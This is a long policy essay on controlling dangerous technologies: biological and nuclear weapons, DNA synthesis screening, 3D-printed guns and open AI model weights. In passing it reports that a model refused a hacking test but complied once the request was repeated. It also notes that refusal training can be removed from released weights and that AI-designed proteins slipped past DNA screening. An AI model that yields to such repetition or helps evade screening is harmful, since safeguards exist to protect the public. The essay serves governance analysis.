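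In an earlier article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) adds to the argument from nuclear weapons, concluding that even a programme with the right information and experts can fail, because success depends on how people work together. Lynn Eden of Stanford University summarises the cases in a review symposium (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*). Soviet planners insisted so rigidly on correct procedure that some scientists faked results. The American programme suffered from poor coordination, repeated reorganisation and low priority. If this is right, a terrorist group could recruit a trained microbiologist and still fail.

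The Soviet case also shows that the barrier has limits. Eden cites a newspaper report, based on a defector's account, that the Soviet Union produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria despite these inefficiencies. A superpower willing to tolerate waste can evidently overcome bad management. The claim that small groups cannot do so rests on far fewer cases, and Aum is the only small group among the five programmes.

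The barrier may also be getting lower. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. When it was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. Eden asked whether the book's argument would still hold after CRISPR, a gene-editing method published in 2012, and thought that researchers would have to study which skills the tool still required. Tacit knowledge protects against misuse only until someone builds the skill into equipment, and companies have good commercial reasons to do that.

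### The bird flu papers

In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, had to decide how dangerous it would be to publish a laboratory method. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had separately modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

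In December the board recommended that the journals withhold key details. It feared that someone could use the data to create and release a highly dangerous virus, according to *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. In February 2012 a panel convened by the World Health Organization instead supported full publication.

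Both scientists revised their papers, and the board met again at the end of March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the members voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further review and revision. They had considered clarifications in the manuscripts, unpublished data on the disease and security information, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012). The day before the decision, the government had introduced a policy requiring federal agencies to review research they funded on fifteen dangerous pathogens and toxins. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

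In December the board had in mind what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an *information hazard*, the risk that true information will cause harm when it spreads. Supporters of publication were more afraid of the effects of withholding. Scientists who monitor bird flu in the wild might miss dangerous changes in the virus, and researchers might lose the freedom to check and build on each other's work. The board itself said it favoured open communication unless the risks were significant and immediate.

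The two sides agreed that the virus was dangerous, and differed mainly over how much a reader would gain from the methods. Professional virologists would gain the most and novices the least, but the virologists were also the people best able to work out the methods themselves. Redaction could not have hidden everything, because by December it was already public that such a virus was possible, which was useful information in itself, as it had been with the atomic bomb. Nobody has publicly linked the papers to any misuse, but this is weak evidence that the board chose correctly, since very few people try to make such weapons in any given decade.

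### Whether AI can teach the missing skill

The argument from tacit knowledge assumes that a learner has either a document or a teacher. Conversational AI models are somewhere between the two. They can answer questions during an experiment and suggest what went wrong from a photograph of a failed one. If this help can replace a mentor, publishing a protocol is more dangerous now than it was in 2012.

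Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Their 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen requests. The participants worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus they worked towards was harmless. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

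The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within what chance could produce. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical analysis that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and more than a doubling. The AI group got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, which suggests that some benefit was real.

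The trial was too small to show whether AI helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but the task proved much harder than expected. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is therefore consistent with AI giving no help or quite a lot. Even so, their model's highest plausible estimate for the three central tasks, 2.35 times the internet group's rate, would mean that roughly 15 percent of novices finished.

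The participants' experience helps explain the modest effect. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for routine procedures but often gave wrong answers when they had to choose specific genetic material, and novices could not easily spot these errors. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Part of the result also counts against the older argument. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group succeeded without a mentor or AI. Videos may already have been teaching skills that written protocols leave out.

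The trial used the best models available in mid-2025, and developers have since replaced them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case, because newer models, more experienced users and better tools could increase the effect. A model that chose genetic material correctly would remove one of the main obstacles participants faced. Once developers released its weights, anyone with suitable hardware could run it.

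The trial also left out a large part of the real problem, which is getting the equipment and materials. Participants received a working laboratory, supplies and, for one of the central tasks, DNA fragments that the organisers had bought ready-made. Someone working in secret would have to get all of these from suppliers, and companies that make DNA to order can check what a customer is asking for.

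## Uranium, synthetic DNA and printed guns: when a physical input can be controlled

A government that cannot keep a design secret may still be able to control something the design needs. Five conditions decide how well this works:

1. Every route to the dangerous result needs the input.
2. Few suppliers can provide it, and users cannot readily make their own.
3. Authorities can measure it, so they can tell when some is missing.
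4. They notice a diversion, meaning a transfer from a permitted use to a forbidden one, early enough to respond.
5. Substitutes are slow to appear.

An input can meet only some of these conditions. For example, inspectors who can measure uranium accurately still have no leverage over a country that mines and refines its own. A condition can also hold for decades before it fails, usually because someone has built a cheaper machine.

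### How inspectors count plutonium and uranium

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, which in practice means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so separating them takes an industrial plant. Reactors produce plutonium, which must then be extracted from intensely radioactive spent fuel. Every known way to make a bomb therefore requires an enrichment plant or a reprocessing plant.

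The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, inspects such plants. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries other than the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ...", as quoted in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. The figures allow for processing losses and serve as a yardstick for inspections.

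Inspectors check for losses by material accountancy, which works like bookkeeping. If a plant begins a period with B kilograms, receives R, ships S and ends with a measured stock of E, then:

material unaccounted for = (B + R − S) − E

Suppose a plant that makes reactor fuel starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500 and ships 480. It should have 220 kilograms on hand. Inspectors count the containers, check their seals and serial numbers, and weigh some of them. They also measure the containers' radiation or send small samples to a laboratory to find out how much plutonium they hold. If the total comes to 217 kilograms, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for.

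The gap may not be a real loss, because instruments are imperfect and some material sticks to the equipment. If the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, chance alone would produce a gap of 3 kilograms or more about one year in fifteen. Inspectors who accept one false alarm in twenty years would investigate any gap above 3.3 kilograms. They would then have a 95 percent chance of detecting a real loss of 6.6 kilograms, which is less than a significant quantity.

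Losses are much harder to detect at a large plant. If a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the standard deviation is 1 percent of that, a loss would have to reach about 260 kilograms, or more than thirty significant quantities, before inspectors could be equally sure of detecting it. The IAEA therefore takes stock more often at such plants and adds cameras and seals. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai plant had separated 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected over about 25 years. Officials later attributed most of the gap to waste, radioactive decay and earlier overestimates. That left 59 kilograms unexplained, but no evidence of a diversion emerged.

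The agency also aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a month if the material is separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and within a year if it is low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing before anyone could use it in a weapon.

A related measure, *breakout time*, is how long a country would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb once it decided to. Most of the work of enrichment comes in the early stages, so a country with a large stock of partly enriched uranium has a short breakout time. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited the country's stockpile of enriched uranium and its centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate the isotopes. American officials estimated that these limits would lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

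The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 percent. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of this material, containing more than ten significant quantities of uranium-235, and estimates of its breakout time had fallen to a week or two. Israel and the United States then bombed its nuclear sites. Iran restricted the inspectors' access, and in the months that followed they could not verify where the stockpile was. Inspectors can still measure uranium as easily as before, but only if a government gives them access to it.

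### The Khan network and North Korea

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch firm that was helping to develop centrifuges for a European enrichment company. He took designs and lists of suppliers back to Pakistan, where his laboratory produced highly enriched uranium for the country's bombs. From the late 1980s he and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They ordered parts from engineering firms in several countries, including one in Malaysia, and shipped many of them through Dubai. In October 2003 American and British intelligence arranged the interception of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

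Khan mainly sold the means of producing fissile material, so his sales did not appear in the accounts at inspected plants. The scarcity of suppliers was the condition for control that failed. Only a few countries could enrich uranium when he began, but centrifuge designs could be copied, and ordinary precision workshops could make many of the parts. Governments were also slow to stop the network, which ran for some fifteen years. A lack of tacit knowledge limited the damage in Libya, which had bought a bomb design and parts for thousands of centrifuges but had assembled very little that worked.

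Inspectors did much better in North Korea, but their success made less difference. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The IAEA analysed samples from the site and concluded that North Korea had done so more than once. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste stores, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. An agreement with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production from 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

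The agency had noticed the discrepancy fourteen years before that test, so measurement and warning both worked. But North Korea had its own uranium ore, reactor and reprocessing plant, so no supplier could cut it off. Other governments had plenty of time but no response whose consequences they would accept, since a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery fire. The condition about timely notice therefore assumes that someone can act on the notice. In the preface to the volume Harris edited, Rosner cites the failure of sanctions on North Korea as an example of how hard enforcement is, even in the best understood field.

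North Korea later showed that inspectors need to be in the country to detect a centrifuge plant. It built a centrifuge hall after the inspectors left, and in 2010 it showed the hall to the American physicist Siegfried Hecker, saying it held 2,000 centrifuges. Khan's network had supplied some of the country's early centrifuges.

Even so, the record is good for a technology that is eighty years old. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Rosner calls it remarkable that there have been so few major violations of the NPT. The IAEA's annual conclusions cover nearly every country, but Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that in India, Israel and Pakistan the agency vouched only for the items under its safeguards. All three have nuclear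 weapons that they built with material outside those safeguards.

Substitutes have appeared slowly. The first enrichment plants were enormous and used as much electricity as a city. Centrifuge plants are much smaller and use far less power, which makes them easier to hide. Lasers might shrink the plants further. James Acton notes in his chapter in Harris's volume that few people paid attention when General Electric bought the rights to a laser process in 2006, because decades of research had not made laser enrichment commercially viable.

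### DNA made to order

Most researchers order their DNA from commercial suppliers instead of making it. Filling these orders turns a digital design into biological material, and RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* calls screening at this stage a "critical point of control".

Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes the two steps of screening from the viewpoint of an executive at a DNA company. The company first compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Checking the sequence alone is not enough, because a university laboratory that studies a disease will often have a good reason for ordering a matching sequence.

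The practice began after researchers made poliovirus chemically in 2002, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and companies used it voluntarily. The US health department issued guidance, which by now recommends that suppliers and customers keep records of transfers of worrying sequences, as ASPR explains in *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*. (ASPR is the department's preparedness office.)

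A company that screens voluntarily pays for it and turns away some orders, which may go to competitors that do not screen, while everyone shares the benefit. Gammack calls voluntary screening an honour system for this reason, and wants the government to regulate his industry. In an FBI-approved test in 2023, MIT researchers placed orders that good screening should have stopped, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled them.

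### The law in late 2026

In 2024 the United States introduced its first framework requiring recipients of federal life science funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screened orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it, as ASPR notes in *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the order's deadline.

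In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, describes the policy's terms. Anyone who receives federal life science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders above a minimum length with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

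The federal screening policy does not bind private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money, so a supplier that serves only them has no duty to screen. A later administration can also rewrite it. Bills in both chambers of Congress would close the gap. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* reports that Senator Tom Cotton's bill, introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of DNA companies signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). In mid-November, NTI was still urging Congress to act and hoped for a law early in the next session.

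Britain had only guidance, issued in 2024. In August 2026 ministers were considering legislation, possibly as amendments to existing laws, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act at the end of 2025. Its duties to screen and report would extend to DNA-making machines, as White & Case explains in *EU Biotech Act*. The proposal, published by the Council of the EU, describes existing national rules as "divergent or absent". The act was still a proposal on 7 October 2026, when a committee of the Austrian parliament debated it, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026).

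Suppliers can post synthetic DNA across borders, so one country's rules can only partly control access to it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules may spread anyway, because foreign suppliers that want American customers will have to meet them. This seems plausible for large suppliers, but the rules would not affect a small supplier that never sells to American laboratories.

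### What weakens the DNA chokepoint

DNA synthesis only partly meets the five conditions. Dangerous microbes occur in nature, and scientists can alter existing DNA without ordering any. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University makes this point in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report on the new American policy, and calls screening one tool among many. Screening protects most against a pathogen like smallpox, which no longer circulates and officially survives in only two laboratories.

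The biggest difference from uranium is that nobody can keep an account of synthetic DNA once cells are copying it. If a company fills a dangerous order by mistake, no later count will reveal the error, so screening has to catch the order before the sale.

The DNA synthesis industry is fairly concentrated, which makes control easier. Companies in a consortium with a shared screening protocol have claimed about 80 percent of the world's capacity. Bench-top synthesisers threaten that concentration because they let laboratories make their own DNA without placing an order. The new American policy requires new machines to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gronvall worries about the many machines already in laboratories, because the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins but does not require it.

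AI weakens screening that compares DNA orders with databases. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that screening software often failed to recognise. The team worked only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the altered proteins would have functioned. Before publishing, it worked with the software's developers on a fix, after which the software caught, on average, about 97 percent of the designs the team thought most likely to keep their function. The team placed the sensitive data with a non-profit organisation that decides who may see them, a compromise that the bird flu researchers of 2012 did not have.

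The repair shows that screeners can respond to a new threat, but the remaining 3 percent means they will have to keep doing so. Regulators have been slower. A standard that would have required companies to catch sequences by their function, regardless of what they resemble, was due to start on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared. The November policy assigned NIST to write standards, subject to available funding.

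Google DeepMind has developed another possible aid, a watermark for AI-designed proteins, which NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes as a proof of concept. A watermark could reassure a supplier that a design came from a tool with safeguards, but it could not identify designs from tools that don't add watermarks.

The people most committed to screening have become more cautious about it. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) wrote *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* for Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security. They want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They report that, with new laboratory techniques, checking gene-length sequences is no longer enough by itself, and that AI agents may defeat many current procedures unless these are improved further. As far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing bench-top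 machines. They remain optimistic, but they are adding programmes on other physical inputs and services, and they say they would give screening lower priority if it stopped working well enough.

### Guns from a file

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a Texan law student, posted files for 3D-printing a mostly plastic pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told his organisation, Defense Distributed, to take them down because it might be exporting arms without a licence, but other websites soon had copies.

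The legal dispute resembled the one over encryption. Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the files were speech. In 2016 an appeals court refused to suspend the export rules while the case continued, because it found that the risk to national security outweighed the harm to the publishers. The Trump administration settled in 2018 by agreeing to let the files go online. A group of states then sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement the day before it would have taken effect. He later struck it down because the government had not followed the proper procedures.

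The government next moved most civilian firearms from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's. Commerce kept a licence requirement for posting gun files online if they are ready to feed into a printer, so the exclusion for published information does not cover them. In 2021 another appeals court held that judges could not review the transfer. None of these federal export cases settled whether the First Amendment protects gun files.

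The rules make the files harder to find on American websites but did not recover existing copies. States have therefore begun regulating other steps. Homeland Security Newswire's *More States Restrict 3D-Printed Firearms* lists six that passed laws in 2026 on printed guns or guns without serial numbers: Colorado, Maine, New Jersey, New York, Virginia and Washington. New Jersey now bars people without a licence from possessing the files. Gun rights groups have sued over some state restrictions on untraceable guns and distributing the files.

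Printers are the only distinctive equipment left to control, and the plastic is an ordinary commodity. The Los Angeles Times, in *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns* (2026), cites an industry estimate that the number of printers worldwide has grown from 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million, with some now costing a few hundred dollars. American police recovered nearly 27,500 privately made guns from crimes in 2023 and reported them to federal authorities, up from about 1,600 in 2017. The figures do not separate printed guns from those assembled from kits, so the share of the rise due to printing is unknown.

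New York and California have passed laws aimed at 3D printers. Governor Hochul signed New York's on 27 May 2026. A task force will recommend standards for technology that blocks printers from making guns, and *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns* reports that the state will eventually act against companies that sell printers without it. The requirement will start in 2029 at the earliest, or later if experts find that the technology is not ready. The law also makes it a crime to unlawfully possess or distribute blueprints for illegal guns.

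California's law, signed on 26 September, is more tentative than the bill first introduced. According to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026), nothing happens until ASTM International, a private standards body, publishes a standard for blocking technology. If the state's justice department then decides that the standard shows the technology is feasible, it has up to two years to write rules. A ban on selling printers without the technology would start a year after that. If no standard appears by July 2029, the department may stop checking for one, and the requirement may never apply.

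Even an effective ban would not cover the millions of printers people already own. Udinmwen (2026), in *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, adds that the software might mistake ordinary machine parts for gun components. Tubes and spring housings have many lawful uses, and small changes to a part's shape can prevent the software from matching it to a library of known parts.

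New York's and California's laws, like the American rule for bench-top DNA synthesisers, rely on the machine to check the file and refuse a forbidden job. Photocopiers already do this with banknotes, which works because central banks print a pattern on the notes for the machines to detect, and a few manufacturers make most of the copiers. DNA synthesis is harder to control this way than banknote copying but easier than gun printing. Bench-top synthesisers are new, expensive and mostly sold to institutions, and a sequence is easier to compare with a list than a shape is. 3D printers were already a household product before anyone proposed that they check files.

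A printed gun still needs ammunition, which governments can regulate. Countries such as Britain, Germany and Japan license its sale, which leaves them some control over printed guns. Ammunition is a poor chokepoint in the United States because most states let adults buy it with little formality and a large quantity is already in private hands, rather than because of any property of the cartridge itself.

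### If atomic bombs had been easy to make

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asks how much the control of nuclear weapons has depended on luck. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered an easy way to release the energy of the atom with materials anyone could buy. Real physicists could not have told from what they knew at the outset that the actual method would require rare isotopes and industrial plants. In the imagined world, the IAEA would have no scarce material to track, and anyone who learned the method could destroy a city.

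If a billion adults could build such a weapon, and one in ten million wanted to use it in a given year, there would be a hundred attacks a year. Deterrence would not stop people who were willing to die. This is why he thinks civilisation would not survive for long without drastic changes. In the real world, a nuclear weapon requires fissile material, so only a few dozen governments could build one and the calculation does not apply.

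If Bostrom is right, the success of nuclear controls is poor evidence that governments could control another dangerous technology, because the same treaties, inspectors and good intentions would have failed if the physics had been different. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are beneficial or mixed, but one might be a discovery that destroys the civilisation that makes it. People can't put a ball back, and they may not know which kind it is before they draw it. He considers slowing dangerous research, reducing the number of people with destructive motives, strengthening global governance, and making preventive policing much more effective, possibly to the point of monitoring everyone at all times.

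Many readers object most strongly to the monitoring. A state that could watch everyone closely enough to prevent home-made bombs could also make itself impossible to remove, which critics consider a comparable catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledges the danger and says he is describing what a vulnerable world would require, without claiming that we live in one.

Others doubt that the urn is a good model, because discoveries are not independent draws. People use earlier ones to defend themselves against later ones, as they do with vaccines. The physicist David Deutsch had already argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that past societies perished for lack of knowledge, which would make slowing research a risk in itself. The objection is fair in general, but it is weak for easy bombs, against which nobody has a defence. However, imagining an easy bomb does not show that any real technology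 is like it. Great destructive power may usually need great industrial effort, with germs the most worrying exception.

R. Scott Kemp argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that many countries could build basic centrifuges largely by themselves, and that limits on supply explain less than people suppose about why more countries don't have nuclear weapons. On this view, most governments that could have bombs have chosen not to, because of alliances, treaties and fear of their neighbours' reactions. Kemp's argument weakens the claim that the physical difficulty of enriching uranium was enough by itself to keep states from building bombs. It matters less for private groups, which Bostrom's scenario is mainly about, because none is known to have enriched uranium for a weapon.

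In Bostrom's story, people can also only discover how hard something is to make, not change it. That is true of a nuclear chain reaction, but less so of machines. Regulators can still require that every new DNA synthesiser run only with authorisation, because few laboratories own one yet. They could have done the same with 3D printers in 2012, when there were about 30,000 in the world.

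## Where model weights fall

The four tests give different results for an AI model at three stages. A developer makes the weights in a training run, people copy the file, and anyone with a copy must run it on chips to use it.

### The three stages in numbers

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) on H100s, AI chips that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia advertises almost twice that speed, but only for calculations in which the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero. Chips in a large training run also spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so suppose they achieve 40 percent of their top speed. Then:

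chips needed = 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000) ≈ 29,000

At up to 700 watts each, the chips would draw about 20 megawatts, not counting cooling. A developer with 1,000 of them would need about eight years.

Suppose the finished model has a trillion weights, each taking up one byte. The file would be one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries one gigabit a second, as many home fibre lines do, would transfer it in 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours.

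To run the model at a useful speed, its holder has to load the whole file into the chips' memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 13 can hold the file, but they leave little room for the text the model is working on. H100s also usually come in servers of eight, so 16 is a more realistic minimum. Training the model on 13 H100s would have taken about 600 years.

| | Copy it? | Recall it? | Count it? | Do without it? |
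|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making: the chips for a large training run | No | Yes, if they are in a known data centre | Largely | Only if someone else supplies the weights |
| Copying: the weights file | Yes, at almost no cost | No | No | Sometimes, if another developer releases a similar model |
| Running: the chips that hold the model | No | Rented chips, yes; a few privately owned ones, rarely | Large services only | No, but many kinds of chip will do |

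For the purposes of technology control, a weights file is much like an encryption program, and a training run is more like an enrichment plant. Running a model falls in between. PGP worked on any home computer, but a large model needs hardware that costs more than a house, though far less than a training run.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) rates the inputs and the product of training on four properties: whether outsiders can detect it, whether its owner can exclude others from it, whether anyone can measure it, and whether few suppliers make it. Computing power rates high on all four. A trained model rates low for detection and measurement, medium for exclusion and high for concentration of supply. The medium rating seems fair, because a developer can keep its weights secret but nobody can get them back after a leak. Supply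 is concentrated because only a few dozen organisations develop the most capable models.

### A large open-weight model of 2026

In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, calculates that the model's 2.8 trillion weights would fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.4 terabytes if compressed to half a byte each.

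Moonshot built it by further training an earlier model, Kimi K3. The published K3 file is about 1.56 terabytes, which would take three and a half hours to download at one gigabit a second. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* draws on a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, for the hardware needs. K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, each with more than three times the memory of an H100, and a service with many users needs several times as many. Mozilla lists 64 or more chips for its own setup. It describes the model as open but says most people who have it can't run it.

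K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its weights to produce each small piece of text, which greatly reduces the calculation needed. This does not shrink the file, and the holder must still keep nearly all of it in memory because the next piece of text may require different weights.

An organisation with modest resources can still run such a model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran a compressed version on cloud servers, and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests. They needed no help from Z.ai, which could not have stopped them.

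### The uranium analogy

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare training an AI model to enriching uranium. Mining and enrichment turn ore into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. Likewise, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow, difficult and expensive, and outsiders may be able to monitor them. The match is loose because chips do the processing and are not the material being processed, so a chip corresponds to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant.

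Sastry and colleagues find the comparison between chips and nuclear material encouraging. Governments have tracked nuclear material for decades, and some steps in making advanced chips have only one supplier, while each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' list has at least six. But they note that chips are not radioactive, so border officials cannot detect them as they can uranium, and that a capable model has a much wider range of uses than enriched uranium.

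Sastry and colleagues admit that the analogy fails when someone releases the weights. A country that obtains a bomb design still has to produce the uranium or plutonium, which is why the Livermore physicists' design would have saved a government so little. Someone who downloads weights can skip the training run that produced them. They think a person with moderate machine learning expertise could use the weights. They conclude that releasing weights threatens controls on compute, whereas the spread of scientific information did not seriously undermine nuclear controls.

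In this analogy, the weights correspond to the enriched uranium, not the bomb design. But anyone who has the weights can copy them, so a developer has to decide before the first download not to release a dangerous model, much as a DNA company has to refuse a dangerous order before shipping it.

The recipient of an open-weight model may avoid much less than 10^26 FLOP of training. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the assumptions above, that is about 1,700 H100s for 100 days. Epoch's more speculative estimate for OpenAI's closed model GPT-5, released in August 2025, is eleven times as high, yet the two models scored within two points of each other on Epoch's index of general ability. The saving is still enormous for an individual or a small company, but a large firm or a government could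 afford to do such a training run itself.

A downloaded model also doesn't change until someone trains it further. Fine-tuning is seldom enough to produce a much better model. Doing so usually takes another large training run. Controls on training chips can therefore still affect who develops the most advanced models, even if they can't affect who uses the models that others have released.

### Selling access instead of releasing the file

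Customers of a closed model never receive the weights, so the company can refuse service to anyone, which makes the service excludable. In 2022 Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, called this approach *structured access*. He proposed that developers let people interact with a system at arm's length, so that developers can limit how people use it and stop them from altering it or taking it apart to get round the limits.

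The developer of a closed model can monitor use, screen requests, ban users, repair a safeguard when somebody defeats it, and withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these options. Before release, it can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but a person who has the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI didn't need to do so when DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused one of its hacking tests, because repeating the request a few times was enough to get the model to comply.

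The release decision therefore partly determines whether a model behaves like a guarded input or like PGP. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only as a service from 23 October 2026 until it published the weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. During those twelve days, it could have cut off any customer or cancelled the release. Publishing the weights reduced Moonshot's control over the model without changing the model itself.

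Before releasing the weights, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training material. On the company's own test of hacking skill, the final version solved 81 percent of the problems, against 90.5 percent for a version without the restriction. The reduction is modest, and someone with the weights could try to train the missing skill back in. Moonshot also attached a licence. Under its terms, for example, a company that sells the model as a service and earns more than $20 million a year must sign an agreement with Moonshot. Like the encryption rules that Netscape obeyed, the licence mainly affects identifiable companies with something to lose.

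Even a closed model's capabilities can spread. Thieves may steal the weights, competitors may train their own models on its answers (a technique called distillation), and another developer may release a model about as good. Users with such an alternative are no longer subject to the original developer's limits, so the value of structured access depends heavily on how soon an open equivalent appears.

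### How soon frontier ability becomes downloadable

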